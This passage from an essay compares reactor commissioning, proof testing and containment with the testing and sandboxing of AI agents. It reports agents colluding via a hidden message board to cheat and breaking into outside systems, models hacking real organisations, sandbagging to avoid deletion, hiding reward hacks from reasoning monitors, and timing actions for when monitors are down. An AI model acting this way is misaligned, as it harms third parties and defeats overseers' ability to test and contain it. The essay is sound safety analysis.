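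The physics also made the nuclear pile easier to control. A single number described how close it was to a runaway reaction, and that number changed smoothly as the builders added layers and moved rods. Under 1 percent of the neutrons emerge seconds late, but because of them a pile barely above critical takes minutes to double its output instead of a fraction of a second. AI developers have nothing as good. The closest equivalent is scaling laws, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's general ability, but no known curve shows how close a model is to acting outside its permissions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes scaling laws as one way to pick out systems that need testing, and accepts that they could miss some dangerous ones.

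### Commissioning a modern reactor

Operators now spread over many months what Fermi did in a few weeks. The sequence for a typical water-cooled reactor is roughly this:

| Stage | What the operator does | What the operator checks against a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cold tests, no fuel | Fills the cooling system and raises the pressure above normal | Whether the pipes and welds hold |
| Hot tests, no fuel | Runs the pumps until their own heat brings the water to working temperature | How far the pipes expand and how much they shake |
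| Fuel loading | Adds the fuel one assembly at a time | The neutron count as the core fills |
| First criticality | Withdraws rods and dilutes the boron in the water, in small steps | The boron concentration at which the reactor becomes critical |
| Low-power tests | Stays below about 5 percent of full power | How strongly the rods and the water temperature affect the reaction |
| Power ascension | Pauses at levels such as 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent | How heat spreads through the core, and how the plant responds to a deliberate shutdown |

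Hold points separate the stages. At each one, the operator may not continue until named people have reviewed the results and signed off on them. Some hold points require the regulator's signature. For example, the owner of a new American plant may not load fuel until the NRC is satisfied that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its licence.

In the boron check, engineers compare the predicted boron concentration with the measured one. A common criterion allows a gap of about 50 parts per million, out of a thousand or more. A gap of 100 probably poses no danger that day, but it means the model of the core predicted the concentration wrongly. Engineers use the same model to calculate what would happen in accidents too dangerous to stage, such as a core melt, so a mild test is valuable as a check on the model behind those calculations.

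Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia, received permission to load fuel in August 2022, became critical in March 2023 and entered commercial service at the end of July. Tests during this period revealed that a pipe in the cooling system shook too much, and the owner delayed the start to add supports. That kind of fault is much cheaper to fix before a plant has run at full power than afterwards.

A developer could copy the stages and sign-offs fairly easily. It could give a new model to a few employees with few permissions, compare the results with a written forecast, and widen access only after someone outside the project has approved it. Writing the forecast is difficult because developers have no way of predicting an AI model's behavior that is comparable to a reactor physicist's model of a core.

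### Hidden failures and proof tests

Some equipment sits idle for years after commissioning, so its failures can go unnoticed. The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI uses car tyres as an example. A flat tyre is an evident failure, because the driver notices it within seconds. A flat spare is a hidden failure, because the driver finds out only when it is needed. Failures in most of a plant's barriers also tend to stay hidden until the barrier is needed.

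The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot happened after a tank's gauge and its separate safety switch both failed. The gauge had stuck repeatedly in the months before, and it stuck again on the night of the accident. The switch should then have stopped the flow of fuel into the tank. It had a lever that staff could move to test it and a padlock to hold the lever in its working position. According to the British regulators' report *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the people who installed and used the switch did not understand what the padlock was for and left it off. The lever dropped, so the switch was already disabled when the gauge stuck that night.

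Engineers look for such faults with proof tests, periodic trials of standby devices. How often to test follows from a short calculation. Suppose a switch fails at a steady rate, and the site tests it at regular intervals and repairs it at once if it is dead. The chance that it fails during an interval is about the rate times the interval. When it does fail, it has on average been dead for half the interval by the time of the next test. So:

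average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

A switch that fails at a rate of 0.02 a year and is tested every year has an average probability of 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or 1 in 100, of not working when needed. If the site tests the same switch only every five years, the probability rises to 0.05, or 1 in 20. A manager who postpones a test to save money is therefore reducing protection, and nobody will notice in normal running.

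The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. If the annual test finds only nine faults in ten, perhaps because the technician checks the sensor but never makes the valve close, the undetected faults build up over the life of the switch. After twenty years without a full test, they add an average of 0.1 × 0.02 × 20 ÷ 2 = 0.02, so the total is about 0.029, almost three times what the simple formula gives. Testing can also do harm. When the Three Mile Island accident began, valves on the emergency water supply were shut, possibly because staff had closed them for a test two days earlier and not reopened them.

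AI developers have many systems that can fail without anyone noticing. For example, a monitor may stop receiving an agent's logs after a software change, and everything will look fine because it raises no alarms. If that happens twice a year and the developer checks once a month, the monitor is not working about 8 percent of the time. Sending a harmless planted violation through the system every hour would reduce that to about 1 hour in 9,000. AI developers can run such tests more easily than chemical companies, which may have to interrupt production to close a valve. But the test should run all the way to the person who has to act, or it will miss failures beyond the monitor, just as the technician's check of the sensor alone missed failures beyond the sensor.

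The average applies only if emergencies arrive at random times. If an agent can tell when its monitor is down and waits until then to act, the monitor will be down every time it is needed.

### How much a clean record can prove

A proof test shows whether a device works today, but showing that something fails very rarely takes far more trials. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

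| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below | Failures a day this still allows, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

If one failure turns up, the tester needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

Two papers from 1993 examined what this means for software that people's lives depend on. In one, Butler and Finelli, the NASA researchers who doubted that anyone could demonstrate independence between program versions, considered the failure rates required of aircraft controls. Under the rule above, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. One test computer would need about 340,000 years, and ten thousand would need 34. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing cannot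 establish failure rates this low.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, someone who knows nothing else about it should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. They also found that other evidence, such as experience with similar programs or mathematical proof, could not support claims of ultrahigh dependability.

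A designer can use two barriers to avoid having to demonstrate an extremely low failure rate for either one. Showing that a single barrier fails at most once in a million times takes three million trials without a failure, while showing that each of two barriers fails at most once in 1,000 times takes 3,000 such trials per barrier. The pair is as reliable as the single barrier if the two fail independently. They rarely do, so the designer should also test them together.

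This arithmetic assumes that the trials are representative, or drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Results from thirty thousand easy questions do not support claims about hard questions or about use by criminals, who search for inputs that cause failures.

Using past test records as evidence of safety assumes that the system stays the same. If a site replaces a valve with another of the same make, the old records are still useful evidence because the two valves share a design and a factory. Further training can change every weight in a model, and even narrow training can worsen its behaviour in other areas. A clean record from before the training therefore describes a different system, and the count of tests without failure starts again. Earlier tests would deserve some credit after a small change if the developer could show which behaviour the change had left alone, but nobody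 can do that reliably yet.

Software developers can repeat thousands of tests on each new version, which no reactor operator could do. Longer agent tasks have reduced that advantage. If each trial takes a day, 30,000 trials take a month even with a thousand copies of the model running in parallel. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it was already planning to release the model's successor in October. A month of testing would have taken up all the time between the two releases, to support a claim that one kind of failure occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 trials.

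### The test at Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. If the plant lost outside power, its diesel generators would need up to about a minute to take over. The staff wanted to know whether the slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until then. Earlier attempts had failed, and a planned shutdown gave them another chance.

The plan for the 1986 Chernobyl test called for the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat. But the electricity grid needed the plant for about nine more hours, so the test fell to the night shift. The reactor's power then dropped almost to zero. The operators pulled out most of the control rods but could raise it to only 200 megawatts, and they ran the test anyway. The staff had also disconnected the emergency cooling system, and they had blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped,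 so that they could repeat the test if it failed. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, graphite sections attached to the descending rods at first strengthened the reaction at the bottom of the core. The power surged and the reactor exploded.

The disabled protections were probably not the most important factor in the accident, although they are the best known. The first international report, in 1986, attributed the accident mainly to operators breaking rules. INSAG-7, the 1992 revision by the IAEA's safety advisers, found that the emergency cooling system would not have changed the outcome. It put much more weight on the reactor's design, especially a shutdown system that could briefly increase the reactor's power.

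Soviet engineers had already measured that defect in 1983, during start-up tests of a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania. The designers knew about the result, and the reactors kept running without a proper fix. The test had worked, but it lacked a hold point, which would have given someone the authority to keep the reactors shut down until the discrepancy was dealt with.

On the night of the Chernobyl test, the reactor was running at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, and Fermi would presumably have stopped at such a clear departure from the plan. The staff had thought of the exercise as an electrical test, so nobody had properly analysed how it would affect the reactor.

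AI evaluators take a similar risk when they remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. In 2026, several tests ended with agents acting outside their test environments. UK AISI ran one of these tests and then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

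### Who tests frontier models

Developers do most of the testing before a release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest flagship model, covers help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has sections on testing by outsiders. The two broad kinds of test are capability tests, which check whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and propensity tests, which check how it tends to behave. The 3/n rule applies mainly to propensity tests. A clean result on a capability test has a different weakness, since the model may have failed at the dangerous task only because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools.

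Some governments and independent organisations test models too. UK AISI examines leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Apollo Research (2026), which specialises in tests for deception, notes that several developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators early access. A developer can presumably also refuse access or allow less time than the evaluators want, whereas Vogtle's owner needed the NRC's approval to load fuel.

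In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that evaluators were struggling with the pace of development and the rising cost of computing, while models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. Thoroughly testing a long task costs about as much as doing the task thousands of times, so testing will probably keep getting more expensive as agents take on longer tasks.

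Most of these tests produce a score, which the developer compares with a threshold or with the previous model's score. OpenAI describes a method closer to Fermi's. Its researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove the old model's answer, and have the new model write one. They use the rate at which the new answers go wrong to forecast the rate after release, then measure the actual rate in real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, justify the method by pointing out that most existing evaluations cover too little, do not resemble real use, and are easy for a model to recognise as tests.

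The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method was right 92 percent of the time when predicting whether a type of failure would become more or less common. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* adds that the researchers counted only types whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so this is a good result, though a reactor physicist has to predict the size of a change as well as its direction. The method also can't yet predict rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in the sample. Still, this seems the best idea in current AI testing, because a wrong forecast teaches the developer something that a passed test would not.

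### Holding back a model

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle more complicated work without help in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra* (Geo News, 2026), which carries Reuters' account, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

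The hold point worked in this case, which is evidence that commercial pressure does not always win. The announcement came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new flagship model would have been welcome, and the faults were not obvious enough to embarrass the company within a day.

OpenAI, though, set the bar, ran the tests and judged the result itself. If its managers had decided that "didn't quite" was close enough, they would not have needed approval from an outside body. The bar also applied to public release. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but used the phrase "extremely high bar" only for models that it ships to users. A reactor's most important hold point comes before the fuel is loaded, whereas an AI developer's own staff may have been using a model for weeks by the time it is up for release.

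OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had gone through the company's existing evaluations, but during limited use by employees it repeatedly worked around restrictions in ways those evaluations had not caught. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but were clearly unacceptable when viewed as a sequence. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it, then restored limited access.

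OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and in part it was. Starting with a few monitored users is similar to running a reactor at 25 percent power before going higher. But a reactor operator expects particular readings at that level, whereas OpenAI was finding out what would happen. To check the repairs, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. This result is encouraging but weaker than it seems, because OpenAI had built the safeguards with those failures in mind. A better check would use failures the designers had never seen. The later evidence is of that kind, since the model was used again for several weeks without a serious breach, but the group of users was limited and the sample is still fairly small.

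### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule fails when a model can recognise a test, and running more trials does not fix this. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 30,000 tests without a failure provide very little evidence about how it behaves outside tests.

Around early 2025, models began to remark that they were being tested. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes the rate of such remarks rising from about 2 percent to 20.6 percent, though those models are now old. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which models also acted on knowing they were being tested. In one, a model deliberately failed a chemistry test after reading a note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The experimenters had planted the note, so the case is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it usually does.

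Even correct behaviour in a test can be hard to interpret. OpenAI has published the reasoning of a model that considered ignoring an instruction, worked out that inspectors could see whether it had, and decided to obey. A grader would have passed it, but the result doesn't show what the model would have done unobserved, which is what a developer cares about.

Developers can make tests more realistic, as OpenAI does by replaying real conversations. They can also check directly whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, by comparing its behaviour when it mentions a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. That comparison works only while models write such thoughts down.

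### Penalising what a model writes

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without completing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Its reasoning often mentions the shortcut, so developers may be tempted to penalise such reasoning.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported in October what happened when Google did this by accident. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main measurements from Google's safety report:

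- Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 percent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the other run.

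The MIRI essay had warned of this in process-safety terms, arguing that training a model to pass a test for deception also trains it to evade the test, which turns evident failures into hidden ones. Google's result comes from a single small run and concerns shortcuts, not deception in general, but it shows and measures this change. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

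Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it also measured the solutions, which did not depend on the model's account of itself. A developer should therefore keep some of its measurements out of training altogether, much as a plant would not let an operator calibrate a gauge that determines the operator's bonus. Developers can still train on some test failures. OpenAI aimed training at its long-running model's actions, and found that when the model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use.

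*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging if the measurement catches silent cheating as well as open cheating. When UK AISI used a monitor to count cheating in its own tests, it treated the count as a lower bound because the monitor might have missed some cases.

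The institute has also used its tests of models before release to track how easy they are to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A monitor's miss rate is therefore likely to be higher on a developer's next model than on the one where it was measured, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

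## Containment

Tests and monitors will miss things, so a developer also needs containment. An agent with no route to outside systems can't harm them.

### Four boundaries around the fuel

A reactor is dangerous mainly because of its fission products, the radioactive fragments that splitting uranium leaves behind. In a pressurised-water reactor, the commonest type, they would have to cross four boundaries to reach the public:

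1. The fuel is a stack of ceramic pellets, each about the size of a fingertip. The ceramic traps most of the fragments where they form and melts only at around 2,800°C.
2. The cladding is a sealed tube of zirconium alloy, a little over half a millimetre thick. It holds the pellets and the gases that seep out of them.
3. The pressure vessel, made of steel about 20 centimetres thick, and the pipes joined to it hold the cooling water, along with anything that leaks from a faulty tube.
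4. The containment building, made of concrete a metre or so thick and usually lined with steel, holds whatever escapes from the pipes.

These boundaries are not fully independent. If a pipe breaks and the water drains away, the cladding overheats. At about 1,200°C, the zirconium reacts quickly with steam and releases more heat, and the pellets may then melt. A single broken pipe can therefore breach the first three boundaries and leave only the building intact.

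Engineers size the building for a design-basis accident, traditionally the sudden and complete break of the largest cooling pipe. The water inside is at about 300°C and stays liquid only because it is under roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure, so much of it turns to steam as it escapes. Engineers calculate how much that steam would raise the pressure in the building, allowing for cold walls and water sprays that condense some of it, and add a margin. The building at a large plant can typically withstand three or four atmospheres above the outside pressure.

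The containment building needs openings for pipes, cables and people. Most pipes that could carry radioactive material out have two valves, commonly one on each side of the wall, so that the pipe can still be closed if one fails. When instruments detect signs of an accident, such as rising pressure, the valves close automatically, typically within about a minute. People use an airlock with an interlock that keeps its two doors from opening at once.

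No containment building is perfectly airtight, so the licence sets an allowable leak rate, often around 0.1 percent of the air inside per day. The operator tests this by sealing the building, raising the air pressure inside to that of the design-basis accident and measuring how fast air escapes. American plants with good results do this only every 10 to 15 years. They test individual valves, hatches and seals more often, and those tests find the great majority of leaks. A leak test checks the building as it stands, so it can reveal a valve left open after maintenance, which a review of the drawings would not.

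Containment can still fail in an accident worse than its design basis. The building at Three Mile Island held nearly all the radioactive material from a half-melted core. At Fukushima, however, engineers had sized the containment for pipe breaks, not for days without power, and radioactive gas leaked out after the pressure rose well above the design value.

### The filters at Windscale

Britain's two Windscale reactors, which made plutonium for weapons, had no containment building. Fans cooled each graphite core by blowing air through it and straight up a chimney about 120 metres high. John Cockcroft, the physicist in charge of Britain's atomic research establishment, insisted on filters when the chimneys were already partly built. The builders had to put the filters at the top, which was awkward and expensive, and people at the site called them Cockcroft's Follies. Cockcroft wanted them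 because radioactive particles had been found near a similar American reactor, though those particles apparently came from a chemical plant.

On 10 October 1957 staff found uranium on fire in one of the reactors. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, though a good deal of the iodine got through, partly because it was a vapour. The authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland for several weeks. Without the filters the contamination would have been much worse.

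A hazard analysis in 1950 would probably have left the filters out, since the engineers did not expect a fire like this one and Cockcroft's own reason for wanting them was mistaken. Containment is valuable because it can work against an accident that nobody has described, provided the barrier can stop what escapes. The filters could stop the dust but not most of the vapour.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

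Laboratories that handle microbes match the strength of their containment to the danger. American guidelines define four biosafety levels:

| Level | Typical microbe | What the laboratory adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | A sink, a door and ordinary good practice |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; ventilated cabinets for work that could create a spray |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward |
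| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits or cabinets; filtered exhaust; decontamination of everything that leaves |

A facility licensed for high containment can still leak if its infrastructure is in poor condition. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near Pirbright, in southern England, where a research institute and a vaccine company shared a site licensed to handle the virus. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains that served both organisations. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work, but nobody had settled who would pay.

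In September 2023 Anthropic borrowed the idea for its Responsible Scaling Policy. AI Safety Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little beyond what a search engine could provide. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level had one standard for protecting the model's weights and another for deploying it, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It first applied level 3 in May 2025, to its model Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help a person with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction.

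The promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on public goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic may well be right about competition, but regulators don't let a laboratory study Ebola in a biosafety level 3 room just because its rivals do, since the levels would then mean little.

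Biosafety is also an imperfect comparison because AI developers learn what containment level a model needs by training and testing it, and by then the model already exists. A biologist can look up the tuberculosis bacterium and prepare the right room before the sample arrives. Biosafety laboratories also never intend to release their microbes, whereas most AI developers train models to sell access to them.

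### The parts of AI containment

The basic unit of containment is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that when a model under test uses a tool, for example to write code, the action runs inside the sandbox, which limits its access to anything outside. The model's weights are usually on other machines, so containing the model itself requires separate protections.

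Network restrictions determine what the sandbox can reach. The strictest useful version allows only one connection, to the service that runs the model.

To contain a model's weights, the developer limits who can open the files and how fast data can leave. If the weights take up a terabyte and the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte a second, copying them out would take more than eleven days, which gives security staff time to notice. Such a cap resembles a reactor's allowable leak rate, and Anthropic included one in its level 3 protections. It doesn't protect small secrets such as passwords, which would get out in a fraction of a second. In 2026, Anthropic also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

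After a launch, the developer can restrict who uses the most dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to vetted security professionals, many of whom had found that ordinary models refused too much of their legitimate work. This barrier can fail if the vetting is poor or if someone obtains a vetted customer's password.

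### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" when it first acknowledged, on 21 July, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents could install software packages through an internal service and were supposed to reach nothing else. Most were supposed to work alone, each in its own sandbox.

OpenAI already had evidence that this boundary leaked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from late August, reports that agents in training runs had begun leaving messages for one another in May. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of these messages, along with forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not understand its significance. Staff closed the gaps they had found, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents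 were on the internet again. They had almost immediately found a gap that OpenAI missed in any checks it made on the rebuilt service.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026), a repost of METR's account. Greenblatt's summary of the findings, under the same title (2026), reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The sandboxes shared a service, which gave the roughly 1,200 boundaries a common cause of failure, as at Browns Ferry, where the cables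 of the emergency cooling systems ran side by side.

Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion themselves and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day.

OpenAI then encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage and ended its own researchers' access to it. It also delayed training runs, began building more isolated sandboxes, tightened access to weights and put more computing power into monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI's technical report also lists regular automated security testing, the closest of these changes to a leak test. Greenblatt's team could not say whether the new boundary holds, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards from the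 investigation.

The test gave agents a reason to try to get past the containment boundary. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for another way. Removing impossible tasks is therefore also a safety measure because it reduces the strain on containment, somewhat like running a boiler at a lower pressure.

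### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests.

The tests required a model to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither had noticed, and Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. The failure, like that of the drains at Pirbright, occurred in a part of the containment that two organisations shared.

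Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could reach at first had not detected anything. The review missed some runs, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, while staff were gathering records for METR. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months because nobody was running a test that would have revealed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

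In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it revised this explanation in September after its researchers had studied the runs in more depth. The case that worried them most was a run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems then installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, its behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

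Some of Anthropic's monitors had the same weakness. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Newer monitors that can block an action before it happens reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but like OpenAI's repairs, they had the advantage of hindsight.

Anthropic conceded in August that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Ee and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth rules this out, however strong the layer. They also cite an accident that shows how quickly a system with several layers can be left with only one working. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. The accident defeated three of the four safety mechanisms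 on one bomb, and only the fourth, a switch, prevented a nuclear explosion.

Anthropic now asks outside testers, and its own staff, to follow these rules when they run cyber tests on unreleased models without the usual safeguards:

- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.
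- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as claims about the environment, which may be false.
- Run a monitor that can end the exercise and alert a person.

### When nobody closed the boundary

UK AISI's incident that July was different because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that this was to match the access a human attacker would have. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

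General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut down the runs within about an hour. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. Its testers must now justify internet access each time instead of having it by default.

CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

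### A gas does not look for gaps

Air leaks out of a containment building at a rate that depends on the pressure and the size of the holes. The operator can measure that rate and tolerate a leak below a set limit. But an agent in a sandbox keeps trying until something works, and a tiny gap may be as useful to it as a large one. It can also pass the discovery on, as OpenAI's agents did. A successful leak test therefore proves less for a sandbox than for a building, because it shows only that the routes the testers tried were closed.

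A pressurised-water plant can also supply electricity without opening the containment, because heat passes through the walls of metal tubes into a second water circuit while the radioactive material stays behind. A model's useful and harmful outputs, by contrast, are both text and commands, and they leave by the same channel. Preventing a coding agent from changing any code would contain it very well but make it useless. Developers can narrow the channel with guards and permissions, but closing it completely makes sense only for some tests and in an emergency.

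A release of weights would also be harder to remedy. The radioactive iodine released at Windscale had a half-life of eight days, so almost none was left after two months. Copied weights don't decay, and whoever has them can make more copies. OpenAI could lock away its research model because, as far as is known, no copy had left the company.

The largest pipe in a reactor stays the same size for the life of the plant, so a containment building strong enough for the design basis in its first year should still be strong enough in its fortieth, if the operator maintains it. AI models keep getting more capable, so controls strong enough for one model may be too weak for the next. In April 2026 a model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and by December, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two newer models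 had broken through a much better defended one in every completed run. OpenAI responded to early results from Astra by strengthening its security controls to suit a model that might reach "Critical", the top cyber level in its Preparedness Framework. This is the right response, but developers need to make it before a model's first test, when they know least about what the model can do.

### Leak tests for a sandbox

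These differences make containment harder for AI, but several of the 2026 failures had little to do with them. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues this in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, calling the Hugging Face break-in more a story about containment than about the attacker. McKerchar thinks the basics of cybersecurity still decide the outcome.

He is clearly right about Anthropic's four cases. The company believes none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A tester could have found the fault in seconds by trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox, whereas a reactor operator has to shut down the plant and pressurise an entire building to test its containment. Sandbox faults like this seem to be common. When Anthropic checked its recent evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, although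 none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

The argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose agents exploited a flaw that even the software's maker did not know about, so a check of the settings would have found nothing wrong. Fixing known leaks before continuing might still have helped. Staff had seen forbidden internet access weeks earlier, and a reactor operator who found a leak would have had to repair and retest the containment building before restarting. A leak test would have been pointless at UK AISI because the testers already knew that the connection was open.

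Some of the ordinary precautions concern what happens after a leak. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, tells organisations to rehearse emergency shutdowns, give agents few permissions and use passwords that expire quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. UK AISI's one-hour response was fast for humans, but an agent can do a lot in that time. Anthropic's new monitor, which blocks an attempted escape and ends the task before alerting anyone, is closer to a reactor's automatic isolation valves.

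Finding a sandbox's unknown flaws takes a tester about as skilled as the agent the sandbox has to hold. Anthropic's rule that the model should first attack its own sandbox provides such a tester, and no other tester will keep pace as reliably with each new model. But the method works only if the model tries its best and reports every gap it finds. A developer that doubts a model's honesty would need another tester, perhaps an older model it trusts more, which may be less skilled.

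## Qualified operators and control of changes

Several of the containment failures of 2026 began with an ordinary decision. OpenAI's staff restarted tests on a service they had just rebuilt, and UK AISI gave new models the internet access it had judged acceptable for older ones. Nuclear and chemical plants control such decisions by restricting who may run the equipment and requiring a review before anyone alters it.

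### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to let out steam, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and twenty minutes.

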